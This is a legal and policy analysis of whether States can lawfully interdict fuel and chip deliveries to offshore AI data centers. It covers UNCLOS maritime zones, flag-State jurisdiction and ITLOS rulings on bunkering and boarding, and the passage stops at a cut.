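# Stopping supplies to offshore AI data centers: maritime interdiction law and the Proliferation Security Initiative

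## Offshore compute platforms and the supplies they need

An offshore compute platform is a floating or fixed structure at sea that houses AI chips and the power to run them. Several companies announced such platforms in 2026, as data centers on land faced slow grid connections, concerns about water and local opposition. Moving offshore avoids many of these obstacles. It can also put the chips outside any country's territory, and governments that want a say in who runs powerful AI have so far relied on the chips being within a country's territory.

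Ships have to bring a platform its chips, spare parts, crew and, in some designs, fuel. A State that cannot lawfully enter the platform might hope to stop these ships instead. Lawyers call this interdiction, which covers stopping, boarding, searching, diverting or seizing a ship or its cargo. States already interdict drug smugglers and sanctions breakers. Since 2003, a group of States has also used a political arrangement called the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) to work together to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their parts. Whether any of these powers applies to a tanker on its way to a data center depends on where the platform floats, which flags the platform and the tanker fly, and what the tanker carries.

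### The projects in late 2026

Panthalassa, a startup in Portland, Oregon, has come closest to computing on the open ocean. Its steel vessels, which it calls nodes, make electricity from waves, run AI chips on board and send the results to shore by satellite. The newest, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 metres) long and had reached its last stop before the sea in early December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Ocean 3 will generate about 30 kilowatts. Ocean 4, which the company plans to sell from 2027, should generate about 200. One rack of AI chips can draw 130 kilowatts, so of the two vessels only Ocean 4 could power a full rack.

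Panthalassa's nodes have no anchor or engine. King (2026), in *Panthalassa's floating, wave-powered data centre technology*, explains that each node is towed out to sea, tips upright, and then travels to its station using only the shape of its hull. Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) puts the intended sites hundreds of miles from any coast and points to the southern Pacific, where waves are almost constant. Mocean Energy, a Scottish developer, has similar plans but has demonstrated less. It wants 500-kilowatt nodes in clusters of up to 100 megawatts (MW), but the unit it tested at sea for 13 months generated about 10 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters*.

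Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, is working on a far larger scale and much nearer to land. Its floating data center has a capacity of 50 MW. In April 2026, two classification societies, private bodies that check ships against technical rules, gave the concept approval in principle (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Heavy Industries Launches Offshore Data Centers to Target Global Market*, 2026). Such approval is an early finding that a design could meet the rules and does not permit operation. In August, one of the societies, the American Bureau of Shipping, gave the same approval to a 200 MW version. ABS (2026) announced this along with a fuller review of the smaller design.

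The first units would go to a river in Texas rather than the high seas. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) reports a projected start in 2028 and says Samsung is still waiting for its American partner, Mousterian, to find a tenant. *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, describes two units on the local grid, with no signed order, and says inland water was chosen over the coast to reduce hurricane risk. Near shore, the design can take power through a cable, but elsewhere it can make its own with fuel cells that run on liquefied natural gas (LNG), as NDTV's *Samsung Plans Floating AI Data Centres On Ships To Meet Growing Demand* explains. Capital Clean Energy Carriers (2026), the shipowner that has joined the project, advertises mobility as its special advantage and mentions sites both on rivers and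 at sea.

Aikido Technologies, a San Francisco company, wants to put 10 to 12 MW of computing inside the base of a floating wind turbine. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* describes a 100 kW trial unit due in Norway in 2026 and a commercial platform off the British coast in 2028. According to IET's *AI data centre onboard floating offshore wind platform targeted for UK waters*, the commercial version would have batteries and a grid connection as backup. It would therefore still be connected to the shore.

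China is the only country with sizable offshore data centers in commercial use, and they are on the seabed. Data Center Frontier reports that a 24 MW site off Shanghai went into full operation in May 2026, with servers in sealed vessels about 35 metres down and power from an offshore wind farm. An older cluster lies off Hainan. Both are in Chinese waters.

All the large projects with known sites are, or will be, located where a coastal State has authority. Only the wave-powered designs are meant for the open ocean, and they are very small.

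The best-known high-seas data center, the "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster", never existed. Del Complex, a fictional corporation created by the artist and programmer Sterling Crispin, announced it in the autumn of 2023, around the time President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The announcement described a barge with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips that would float in international waters, out of reach of AI regulation, and would count as a sovereign State. Some media reported this as fact, which is evidence that people found the idea believable, but the cluster should not appear in any list of projects.

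### A 50 MW platform and what it consumes

No company has announced a large fuel-burning platform for the high seas, but one is worth analyzing because it would have enough chips in one place to matter and could not run without deliveries. The example used here is a platform with the same capacity as Samsung's, 50 MW, and diesel engines that convert 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity. A tonne of diesel holds about 43 gigajoules (GJ).

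- Electricity per day: 50 MW × 24 hours = 1,200 megawatt-hours = 4,320 GJ
- Energy in the fuel: 4,320 GJ ÷ 0.40 = 10,800 GJ
- Diesel per day: 10,800 GJ ÷ 43 GJ per tonne ≈ 250 tonnes
- Time that 10,000 tonnes lasts: 10,000 ÷ 250 = 40 days

A small tanker with 10,000 tonnes aboard would therefore have to call about nine times a year, for as long as the platform runs.

Some of the 50 MW goes to pumps, cooling and losses rather than to the computers. The developer of the Shanghai site claims that total power there is about 1.15 times what the computers use, which is a fair, if generous, assumption for a platform cooled by seawater. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 AI chips, draws roughly 130 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes.

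- Power for the computers: 50 MW ÷ 1.15 ≈ 43.5 MW
- Racks: 43,500 kilowatts ÷ 130 kilowatts ≈ 330
- Weight: 330 × 1.4 tonnes ≈ 460 tonnes

That makes about 24,000 chips. The racks would fill 33 forty-foot containers at ten racks each, and one small cargo ship could deliver them in one voyage. Every two days, the platform burns diesel weighing as much as all its racks combined.

A State can therefore try to stop the fuel every few weeks, but it has to stop the chips before they are installed. After that, stopping cargo ships can only keep out replacements and upgrades. There may be no opportunity to stop the original chips at sea. ABS (2026) describes a Samsung method that combines construction and the fitting of equipment in one shipyard process, so a platform could leave the yard with its racks already installed. The chips would then have travelled to a shipyard in some State's territory,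 where export controls are the natural tool.

The 40-day estimate assumes that the operator does nothing to prepare. A larger tanker of 100,000 tonnes, moored alongside the platform, would hold 400 days of fuel. The operator could also switch off most of the racks. At a tenth of full power, 10,000 tonnes would last about 400 days, provided the platform had several small engines and ran only the ones it needed. An interdiction would therefore take effect within weeks only if the operator bought fuel as it went. If the operator had already filled its tanks, the interdiction would work slowly and might only reduce the platform's output for the first year.

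A platform running on LNG would still depend on regular fuel deliveries. If its fuel cells reached 55% efficiency, generating 50 MW would take about 160 tonnes of LNG a day. LNG has to stay at about −162 °C, so a year's supply is harder to store than with diesel and fewer ships can deliver it. An operator worried about interdiction would therefore probably choose diesel.

A wave-powered platform needs no fuel, so there is no fuel tanker to intercept, which would otherwise be the most regular target. It still needs servicing, because salt water corrodes seals and connectors, and marine crews have to reach the equipment or haul it in. It is unclear how often they would need to do this. According to Data Center Frontier, the servers in Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed module sunk in the North Sea, failed at one-eighth the rate of a matching group on land, which suggests that sealed hardware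 can go a long time without a visit. But AI racks draw far more power than Natick's ordinary servers, and a platform in the Southern Ocean would pitch about for years, whereas Natick sat still on the seabed.

Size also limits what the wave-powered designs can do. Generating 50 MW would take 250 Ocean 4 nodes, each a vessel that must be towed separately from port. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links, and Data Center Frontier considers satellite-linked nodes an unlikely choice for that. They suit inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. For now, the platforms that would be hardest to cut off from supplies are also the least useful for building new frontier models.

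### Maritime zones and the flag State

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides the sea into zones by distance from the coast. The distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and start at the baseline, normally the low-water line along the shore. About 170 States have joined the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts most of the rules on navigation as customary law, which binds States whether or not they have signed a treaty.

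| Zone | Extent | Authority of the coastal State |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waters | Rivers, ports and other waters on the landward side of the baseline | Full sovereignty, as on land |
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Sovereignty, but foreign ships may pass through if they do no harm |
| Contiguous zone | Up to 24 nautical miles | Power to prevent and punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws on its territory or in its territorial sea |
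| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Up to 200 nautical miles | Listed economic rights, among them fishing, seabed resources and energy from water, currents and winds; no sovereignty |
| High seas | Beyond every State's EEZ | None |

The contiguous zone overlaps with the EEZ, and a State has an EEZ only if it claims one, as nearly all coastal States do. Samsung's Texas units would float in internal waters, where American law applies as it does on land. Panthalassa's plans are harder to place because "hundreds of miles" from a coast can be inside or outside the EEZ, whose outer limit is 200 nautical miles (about 230 ordinary miles), and a vessel without an anchor can cross that limit. A node 150 miles off Washington State would be in the American EEZ, and one 400 miles off would be on the high seas unless it had drifted towards another State's islands.

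No State has sovereignty over the high seas. Article 87 of UNCLOS opens them to all States and lists freedoms they have there: navigation, overflight, laying cables and pipelines, building artificial islands and other installations that international law permits, fishing, and research. Each State must have due regard for the interests of other States using these freedoms. The list does not mention data centers, but it gives only examples, and nothing in the Convention forbids computing at sea.

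Under Article 92 of UNCLOS, a ship must sail under the flag of one State only, the State where it is registered. On the high seas, it is subject to that State's exclusive jurisdiction, except in exceptional cases that UNCLOS or another treaty expressly provides for. Another State's warship may hail a tanker there and ask where it is going, but it may not board the tanker just because its captain objects to the destination. The few exceptions in UNCLOS concern matters such as piracy and statelessness, and do not include the supply of computers.

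The flag State has duties as well as exclusive power. Article 94 requires it to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, including safety, crewing and inspection. Some flag States do this badly. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, much of it for owners who live elsewhere, and some other registries are far weaker. Article 94's remedy for neglect is mild. A State with clear grounds to think that a flag State has lost proper control of a ship may report the facts to the flag State, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, act, but the reporting State gains no right to board.

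Under Article 58, these rules also apply in the EEZ, so far as they are compatible with the coastal State's rights there. A foreign tanker 100 nautical miles offshore is therefore still mainly under its flag State's jurisdiction, though the coastal State has powers over some of the tanker's possible activities.

The right to stop a supply ship depends mainly on that ship's own flag. Suppose the platform is registered in Liberia, the fuel tanker in Panama and the ship carrying the racks in the Marshall Islands, and an American company owns the platform. Liberia's permission to board the platform would give no right to stop the Panamanian tanker. The United States could prosecute or fine the company at home, but it could not board either supply ship on the high seas just because an American company owns the platform. An operator that changes fuel suppliers changes the flag State that has to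 consent, and it can do so every 40 days.

### Four variants of the platform

The legal questions raised by the same 50 MW platform depend on who owns it and where it is. In the first variant, a private company owns it, registers it under a foreign flag and keeps it on the high seas. A State that objects cannot rely on its territory, its flag or its economic zone, so it needs a flag State's consent or an exception that lets it act without consent. This is the hardest case for interdiction in peacetime. It assumes that the platform can have a flag, which depends on whether the law treats it as a ship or an installation.

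The second variant is a stateless platform, which its owner never registered, which flies a flag it has no right to, or which the flag State has struck off its register. Del Complex's barge would have been stateless, since declaring a vessel to be a country does not give it a nationality that other States must recognise. A stateless platform has no flag State to protest on its behalf, but this does not by itself expose its suppliers to interdiction, because a tanker bound for the platform with valid Panamanian papers still has a flag State.

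In the third variant, the platform is moored in a coastal State's EEZ, say 100 nautical miles out. The coastal State has rights over energy production and certain structures in the zone, and may be able to use those rights to control the platform. Other States have no such rights and are in roughly the same legal position as on the high seas. If the coastal State welcomes the platform, perhaps for the fees, States that object to it are no better off than in the first variant.

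A State at war runs the fourth platform, for instance to analyse intelligence or plan strikes. The law of naval warfare then applies, and it allows an enemy to act against shipping in ways that would be unlawful in peacetime, including capturing neutral ships and their cargo under certain conditions. The enemy may therefore be able to capture a Panamanian-flagged tanker carrying diesel to the platform, even if it could not lawfully have interfered with the same tanker a month earlier.

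## Who has authority over the platform and its fuel deliveries

A flag State has authority over a private platform on the high seas only if the platform can have a flag, and the nationality rules in UNCLOS are written for ships. If the platform is an installation, different articles apply, and inside an exclusive economic zone they give the coastal State authority over it. The tanker that brings the diesel is clearly a ship, so its legal status is simpler, although the platform's status still affects what a coastal State may do when the tanker makes a delivery.

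### Ship or installation

*Competing Uses of the Exclusive Economic Zone* (Sun, 2025) points out that UNCLOS uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Treaties made through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, define a ship as a vessel of any type, including floating platforms and floating storage units, though they exempt platforms or relax the rules for them while they work on the seabed. But these treaties deal with matters such as pollution, where a wide definition covers more polluters, and they do not settle who has jurisdiction under UNCLOS.

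In 2023 McDonough Monroy, a doctoral researcher at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, analyzed the legal status of Del Complex's fictional barge, which he took to be a real proposal. He starts by treating the barge as an artificial island. He then notes that the company's sketches hint at self-propulsion, and argues that a structure able to navigate, "whether alone or with the aid of other vessels", might be a ship. The second half of that test is too broad, because tugs can move almost anything that floats and nearly every floating structure would therefore count as a ship.

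Propulsion is a better guide when considered together with what the structure does. A unit with engines that moves between sites is probably a ship. A barge that stays moored for years looks more like an installation, even if it arrived under tow. Many lawyers treat mobile drilling rigs as ships while they travel and as installations while they drill. On that approach, the 50 MW example platform would become an installation when its crew connected the moorings, and could later become a ship again. Panthalassa's nodes are harder to classify because they travel without an engine.

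In the EEZ, the coastal State's authority over the platform depends largely on how the platform is classified. Article 60 of UNCLOS gives the coastal State the exclusive right to build, authorise and regulate artificial islands, as well as installations and structures that serve economic purposes. It also gives that State exclusive jurisdiction over them, including under its customs, tax, health, safety and immigration laws. A commercial data center serves an economic purpose, so an operator would need the coastal State's permission to moor one 100 nautical miles offshore.

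Authority is less certain over a platform that a foreign navy runs. During the negotiations on UNCLOS, several delegations, particularly from Africa, proposed requiring the coastal State's authorisation for every installation in the zone, including military ones. The conference did not adopt this proposal. A purely military installation may therefore fall outside Article 60 unless it could interfere with the coastal State's own rights in the zone. If the platform is a ship that a government uses only for non-commercial service, it is immune from every State's jurisdiction except its flag State's.

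If a private operator instead keeps an engine aboard and insists that its platform is a ship, the coastal State has to find its authority elsewhere, mainly in Article 56, which gives it economic rights in the zone. Those rights include energy production, so they cover Panthalassa's nodes whether or not the nodes are ships. Article 56 is a weaker basis for authority over a diesel-burning ship, which uses little from the zone except cooling water and space. Where UNCLOS gives a right to neither side, Article 59 calls for a solution based on equity and the interests involved, so an operator or a navy would find the outcome hard to predict. The coastal State's best argument is probably that a vessel kept in one place for years to run a business is an installation, even if it is registered as a ship.

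Outside every EEZ, Article 87 allows installations but does not say who has jurisdiction over them. McDonough Monroy infers from Articles 208 and 214 that the State that deploys an installation has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Those articles support this only weakly, because they tell coastal States to control pollution from seabed work and structures under their own jurisdiction. Article 209 is more relevant because it covers deep-sea mining beyond national jurisdiction, and requires States to regulate installations that fly their flag, are on their register or operate under their authority. The drafters evidently expected some State to be responsible for such an installation, but they left no general rule for choosing between the State of registration, the State that gave permission and the owner's home State.

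A fixed platform could also come under a coastal State's authority beyond 200 nautical miles. Some continental shelves extend further, and Article 80 applies the rules in Article 60 to installations on them. McDonough Monroy notes that a platform floating freely above such a shelf would not be covered.

Registering the platform as a ship is the safer choice for an operator on the high seas, because registration brings a known set of rules and a government that can object if another navy boards the platform.

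### Why a platform cannot become its own State

In its announcement, Del Complex proposed to avoid the problem by making each barge a country. It relied on the 1933 Montevideo Convention, which lists four criteria for a State: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other States. A platform with a rotating crew would have difficulty meeting the first two. Article 89 of UNCLOS is another obstacle because it bars States from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas.

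Sealand is the usual test case for such claims. It is a fort that Britain built in the North Sea during the Second World War, about 12 kilometres off the Suffolk coast (McDonough Monroy calls it an oil platform). Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied it in 1967, when Britain's territorial sea was three nautical miles wide, and declared it independent. The next year an English court declined to try Bates and his son on firearms charges because the fort lay outside British waters. The ruling was about how far English criminal law reached, though Sealand's supporters treat it as recognition of independence.

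In 1978, the administrative court in Cologne considered Sealand's statehood more directly. A man who had acquired Sealand "citizenship" wanted a declaration that he had thereby lost his German nationality. The court refused, holding that a man-made structure standing on the seabed was not State territory and that the few people who used the fort did not form a permanent community. In 1987, Britain widened its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles, which brought the fort inside it. McDonough Monroy observes that no State has ever recognised Sealand, and he sees no sign that any will.

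A floating data center would have a weaker claim to statehood than Sealand, which is fixed in place. Its owner would gain nothing by declaring independence and would lose the protection of a flag state.

How much the owner would lose if the barge were stateless is disputed. McDonough Monroy writes that a stateless barge would "undoubtedly" come under universal jurisdiction, so that every State could enforce its own laws there. That conclusion goes further than the text of UNCLOS. Article 110 lets a warship board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, check its papers and, if suspicion remains, examine it further. It does not provide for arresting the crew, seizing the computers or shutting the platform down. Some governments, including the US government, hold that any State may apply its laws to a stateless ship, while others look for a connection such as the owner's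 nationality.

Universal jurisdiction also normally depends on conduct. Every State may punish piracy because international law treats it as a crime wherever it happens, but no comparable rule makes it a crime to run AI chips at sea. So even on the American view, a State that boarded the platform would have nothing to enforce unless it had a domestic law that applied to foreigners computing on the high seas.

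Article 110 covers only ships, which leaves a further gap if the platform is an installation. McDonough Monroy acknowledges that UNCLOS provides for stateless ships but not for artificial islands that have no responsible State. A government might argue that it could act against such a structure by analogy with stateless ships, but this argument would not extend to a properly flagged tanker supplying it.

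### Safety zones and the *Arctic Sunrise*

A coastal State with jurisdiction over an installation in its EEZ may also declare a safety zone around it under Article 60. The zone may normally extend no more than 500 metres from the installation's outer edge, though international standards or an IMO recommendation can allow more. All ships must respect it. UNCLOS has no matching provision for a commercial platform on the high seas. The platform's flag State could publish a warning and ask ships to keep clear, but it could not close the surrounding water to foreign vessels.

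A tanker has to come well inside the 500-metre safety zone to pump diesel to the platform, but the zone's legal purpose is the safety of navigation and of the installation. A rule keeping tankers away in heavy seas easily fits that purpose. If the coastal State wants to cut off the fuel because it objects to the computing, its jurisdiction over the installation is a better legal basis than the safety zone.

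The leading decision on enforcing the law around a platform came out of a Greenpeace protest. In September 2013, activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged ship, went by inflatable boat to the Prirazlomnaya, a Russian oil platform in Russia's EEZ, and tried to climb it. The next day, while the ship was outside the platform's safety zone, Russian officers boarded it by helicopter and detained all 30 people aboard. The Netherlands took Russia to arbitration under UNCLOS, but Russia refused to take part.

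The tribunal accepted in its 2015 award that Russia could enforce its laws inside the 500-metre safety zone. Outside it, Russia needed another legal ground, and the obvious one was hot pursuit, the right under Article 111 to chase a ship that has broken the coastal State's laws and arrest it further out. The chase must begin while the ship or one of its boats is in the zone where the law applies, and must continue without a break. Russia had broken off its pursuit before the boarding, so the arrest was unlawful.

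Sun notes that the tribunal also treated protest at sea as a lawful use connected with navigation. A coastal State must tolerate some nuisance from protests, but may act to prevent danger or serious interference with the platform's work. A tanker making an orderly delivery causes neither danger nor serious interference. The tribunal later awarded the Netherlands just under €5.4 million (Kill, 2018, *Arctic Sunrise Arbitration (Netherlands/Russia) (Award on Compensation) (Perm. Ct. Arb.)*).

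The award means that a coastal State should act while the tanker is alongside the example platform, or start a proper pursuit from there. If its officers watch the tanker finish delivering fuel, follow it for a day and then board, the State will probably lose its case.

### Tribunal rulings on refuelling at sea

Nobody has litigated a fuel delivery to an offshore data center. The closest rulings concern tankers that sold diesel to fishing boats and yachts, a trade called bunkering. They come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg that UNCLOS set up.

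The first was *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, decided in 1999. *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001) describes the *Saiga* as Cypriot-owned, Scottish-managed and chartered by a Swiss company, but it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which brought the case. In October 1997 the ship refuelled three fishing vessels in Guinea's EEZ. Guinean patrol boats caught it the next day, south of the zone, and fired on it. Two men aboard were injured, one Ukrainian and one Senegalese. Guinea convicted the captain of smuggling and confiscated nearly 5,000 tonnes of diesel, enough to run the example platform for about 20 days.

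ITLOS rejected Guinea's claim that its customs law applied up to 250 kilometres from the coast. The tribunal said that in the EEZ beyond the contiguous zone, a coastal State's customs laws apply only to artificial islands, installations and structures. That remark was not needed to decide the case, since the *Saiga* had not been near an installation, but it follows the wording of Article 60. A moored data center is therefore one of the few places in the EEZ where customs officers can enforce the coastal State's customs laws. Guinea's plea of hot pursuit also failed, partly because its boats had not given a proper signal to stop and had interrupted the chase.

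The judgment is best known for its standard on the use of force. UNCLOS has no general rule about force in arresting ships, so ITLOS drew on wider international law. Officers must avoid force where possible and otherwise use no more than is reasonable and necessary. They should first signal the ship to stop, by sound or light. If that fails, they may take further steps such as firing across the bow. They may use force against the ship itself only as a last resort, after a warning and with every effort not to endanger life. The Guineans had fired live rounds at a heavily laden tanker with a top speed of about ten knots, and kept shooting after they had boarded without resistance. ITLOS awarded US$2,123,357 plus interest. The standard applies even when a State has the right to board, so a patrol entitled to stop a tanker at the example platform could still break the law by using too much force.

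The *Saiga* judgment left open whether a coastal State can regulate bunkering in its EEZ. The 2014 judgment in *M/V Virginia G* partly answered that question. Guinea-Bissau had arrested the Panamanian tanker in August 2009 for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its EEZ without permission. It held the ship for 14 months and confiscated the cargo, according to García-Gallardo and Mizzi (2015), whose law firm represented Panama.

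ITLOS (2014) found that a coastal State may regulate the bunkering of foreign vessels that fish in its EEZ, as part of managing its fish stocks, and cited State practice since UNCLOS as confirmation. It reasoned that this bunkering is directly connected with fishing, because refuelling at sea lets the boats keep fishing without returning to port. It added that coastal States have no such power over other bunkering unless UNCLOS provides otherwise.

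The tribunal therefore upheld Guinea-Bissau's boarding and arrest of the ship, but not its confiscation of the ship and its fuel. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported at the time that the tribunal considered confiscation unnecessary either to punish the violation or to deter another. The tribunal also found that Guinea-Bissau had failed to notify Panama. It awarded modest damages of about US$388,500 for the fuel and €146,000 for repairs.

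The 2019 judgment in *M/V Norstar* dealt with the high seas. From 1994 to 1998 the *Norstar*, also Panamanian, sold diesel to large yachts in the Mediterranean outside the territorial seas of Italy, France and Spain. The fuel had left port untaxed as ship's stores, and Italian prosecutors alleged tax fraud, arguing that the yachts then brought it back into Italy without paying duty. At Italy's request, Spain seized the tanker in the bay of Palma de Mallorca in September 1998.

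No Italian ship had interfered with the *Norstar* at sea, and the ship had no freedom of navigation in Spanish internal waters. According to Honniball (2019), this left ITLOS to consider whether a State could violate freedom of navigation merely by extending its law to a foreign ship on the high seas. A State that does so exercises prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules for certain conduct, which is distinct from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to act on those rules by boarding or arresting.

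In *The M/V "Norstar" Case (Panama v. Italy)* (2019), ITLOS ruled for Panama by 15 votes to 7. It held that bunkering on the high seas is part of the freedom of navigation, and that only the flag State may apply its laws to it, apart from exceptions in UNCLOS or another treaty. Another State that makes the activity a crime breaches Article 87, even if it waits until the ship is in port to make an arrest. The seven dissenting judges objected strongly to this broad view of the flag State's exclusive jurisdiction. Many States punish some conduct on foreign ships, particularly by their own nationals, and the majority's wording leaves it unclear how much of this remains lawful.

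The *Norstar* case also shows how long a legal remedy can take. An Italian court acquitted all the accused in 2003 and ordered the ship's release, but the owner never collected it, and a waste company bought it for scrap in 2015. ITLOS rejected Panama's claims for lost profits but awarded US$285,000, the ship's value in 1998. With interest, the total was roughly US$494,000 by the date of the judgment, more than 20 years after the seizure.

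### A tanker on its way to the platform

In this example, a Panamanian tanker is carrying 10,000 tonnes of diesel, enough to run the platform for 40 days. The table does not cover armed conflict, Security Council measures or the narrow exceptions, such as piracy, that allow any State to act.

| Platform | Who can order it to refuse the fuel | Who can stop the tanker |
|---|---|---|
| In the territorial sea | Coastal State | Coastal State, once the tanker is in the territorial sea to make the delivery |
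| Moored in the EEZ | Coastal State | Panama anywhere at sea; probably the coastal State at the platform |
| In the EEZ and legally a ship | Its flag State; the coastal State's power is disputed | Panama |
| On the high seas under a flag | Its flag State | Panama |

A coastal State that objects to a platform moored in its EEZ can first refuse the operator a permit, or grant one that forbids fuel deliveries without a licence. If a tanker comes anyway, the State has a good argument for boarding it at the platform, because the State's customs law applies there under Article 60 and the *Arctic Sunrise* tribunal accepted enforcement within the safety zone. *Virginia G*, which concerned the refuelling of fishing boats, offers a parallel because the platform also needs fuel to keep working.

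Article 73 expressly allows a coastal State to board and arrest ships to enforce its fishing laws, but UNCLOS contains no equally explicit power for deliveries to installations. Panama could therefore accept that the platform must obey the coastal State and still deny that this exposes a foreign tanker to arrest. The coastal State probably has the stronger argument while the hoses are connected, because a power to regulate imports at an installation would mean little if officers could not stop the delivery. Its argument would be much weaker if it boarded the tanker 50 nautical miles away on suspicion that it was heading to the platform. The *Saiga* judgment rules out a general customs zone, and a ship still on its way has not yet delivered anything. Under *Virginia G*, confiscating the whole cargo could also be excessive if a fine would be enough.

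If the platform counts as a ship, the coastal State has less authority over its fuel deliveries. They become bunkering of a vessel that is not fishing, which is outside the coastal State's general control under *Virginia G*. Sun reads the later cases as treating it as plausible, without finally deciding, that such bunkering falls within the freedom of navigation. Pollution rules might still allow some control, particularly after a spill, but coastal States largely have to apply international pollution standards and cannot set stricter ones to keep a tanker away.

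Under the majority's reasoning in *Norstar*, a State's law making it a crime for foreign ships to refuel an unlicensed AI platform on the high seas would be unlawful. Arresting a tanker under that law would also be unlawful, even if the State left it alone at sea and arrested it months later in port. Italy at least had a connection with its own territory, because it alleged that the diesel came back to Italy untaxed. Diesel that the platform burns never comes back, so a State that wanted to rely on effects at home would have to point to the computing, which is several steps removed from the tanker.

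*Norstar* does not prevent a State from controlling what leaves its own fuel terminals. It is less clear whether a State can forbid its nationals to supply a platform. European States used such laws against offshore radio stations, but these laws seem open to legal challenge if they apply to nationals working on foreign ships. The platform's own flag State is in a stronger legal position because it can order the operator to stop taking fuel without acting against the tanker.

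In the newest ruling, from May 2026, a special chamber of ITLOS unanimously found that Equatorial Guinea had acted unlawfully when it intercepted a ship far from its own coast (ITLOS, *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case (Marshall Islands/Equatorial Guinea)*, 2026). In August 2022 one of its naval vessels had ordered the *Heroic Idun*, a supertanker flying the Marshall Islands flag, to follow it to port while the tanker was drifting in the EEZ of São Tomé and Príncipe. Nigeria had asked for the arrest, alleging that the ship had entered Nigerian waters to load oil without approval, and Equatorial Guinea defended it as action against piracy. Threatening force to make the ship change course was enough to breach its freedom of navigation, and nothing in Nigeria's messages described an attack on another ship, which piracy requires.

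Equatorial Guinea had also relied on a regional code of conduct against maritime crime, but the chamber held that such a code gives its members no extra powers over ships from States that have not signed it. If two neighbouring States agreed to cut off an AI platform, their agreement would likewise give them no extra powers over a Panamanian tanker unless Panama had signed it too. The chamber also rejected a fine for entering Equatorial Guinea's own EEZ without permission, so a coastal State cannot keep supply ships out of its EEZ just by requiring a permit.

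The compensation came to about US$12.1 million and €2 million, the most ITLOS has ever awarded, according to Maritime Review's *Landmark judgement against African State*. A government determined to stop the fuel might still be willing to pay that. Equatorial Guinea held the ship for 92 days, more than twice as long as 10,000 tonnes of diesel would last the example platform, and the judgment came almost four years later. The United States faces less risk of such a judgment because it is not a party to UNCLOS and has not accepted the convention's compulsory procedures for settling disputes.

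## Boarding a supply ship without the flag State's consent

A foreign warship can board the Panamanian tanker on the high seas without Panama's consent only under the right of visit. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets warships stop merchant ships under this right on a short list of suspicions. Governments that boarded oil tankers in 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on the suspicion that the ship had no nationality. That ground would apply to a supply ship only if there were a problem with its registration.

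### Grounds and procedure

Article 110 of the convention (United Nations, 1982) bars a warship from boarding a foreign merchant ship on the high seas unless a treaty gives it that power or it has reasonable ground to suspect one of the five things in the table. The same rule applies in EEZs. Military aircraft and clearly marked government ships, such as coast guard cutters, have the same right to board. Just Security's *Was the Visit and Seizure of the Skipper*, a legal analysis of an American tanker seizure, points out that four of the five grounds come with fairly clear rules on what the boarding State may do next, but statelessness does not.

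| Suspicion | What the boarding State may do if it is right | Could it cover a delivery to the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Seize the ship and try the crew | No; piracy requires violence, detention or plunder for private ends |
| Slave trade | Free the slaves; prosecution falls mainly to the flag State | No |
| Unauthorised broadcasting | Arrest those responsible and seize the equipment, if Article 109 gives that State jurisdiction | No |
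| No nationality | UNCLOS does not say | Yes, if the ship's registration is false or cancelled |
| Same nationality as the warship | Apply its own law as flag State | Only if the ship is hiding its real registration |

A cargo of diesel or AI chips gives a foreign warship no right to board a ship without the flag State's consent, and neither does a cargo of cocaine or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Article 108 calls for States to cooperate against drug smuggling, but CIMSEC's *Why Do Nations Voluntarily Limit Their Jurisdictional Reach Over Stateless Vessels?* notes that outside territorial waters enforcement stays almost entirely with the flag State. In 2002, Spanish forces stopped the *So San* as a suspected stateless ship and found ballistic missiles, but the missiles still went on to Yemen.

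A government could not use the platform's satellite link to invoke the broadcasting ground. Article 109 defines unauthorised broadcasting as radio or television meant for the general public, and the link sends results ashore to paying customers. The tanker is also not broadcasting anything. The last ground depends on the ship's registration, so American ownership of a tanker registered in Panama would not satisfy it.

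If a patrol ship meets the tanker 500 nautical miles from land, the patrol ship's captain needs reasonable ground for suspicion to board it. UNCLOS does not define the phrase, but suspicion usually rests on a missing flag, a registration that the claimed registry denies, or a ship that transmits one identity and displays another. The suspicion must concern one of the grounds listed in Article 110, so knowing that the tanker is headed for an offshore data center is not enough.

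If there is a ground for boarding, the warship may send a boat under an officer's command to check the tanker's papers and, if suspicion remains, examine the ship further "with all possible consideration". According to Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*, an American boarding team usually looks for documents or asks the master which State registered the ship, and diplomats then ask that State to confirm. If Panama confirms the registration, the suspicion is gone and the team has to leave, even if it has found 33 containers of AI racks during the check. The limits on force that ITLOS set in *Saiga* apply throughout.

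A wrongly suspected ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage, provided it did nothing to justify the suspicion. A tanker that painted over its name or transmitted a false identity could therefore lose its claim. If a tanker has nothing to hide, a document check delays it by hours, which hardly affects a platform that takes on 40 days of fuel at a time.

### Naval tankers and other government ships

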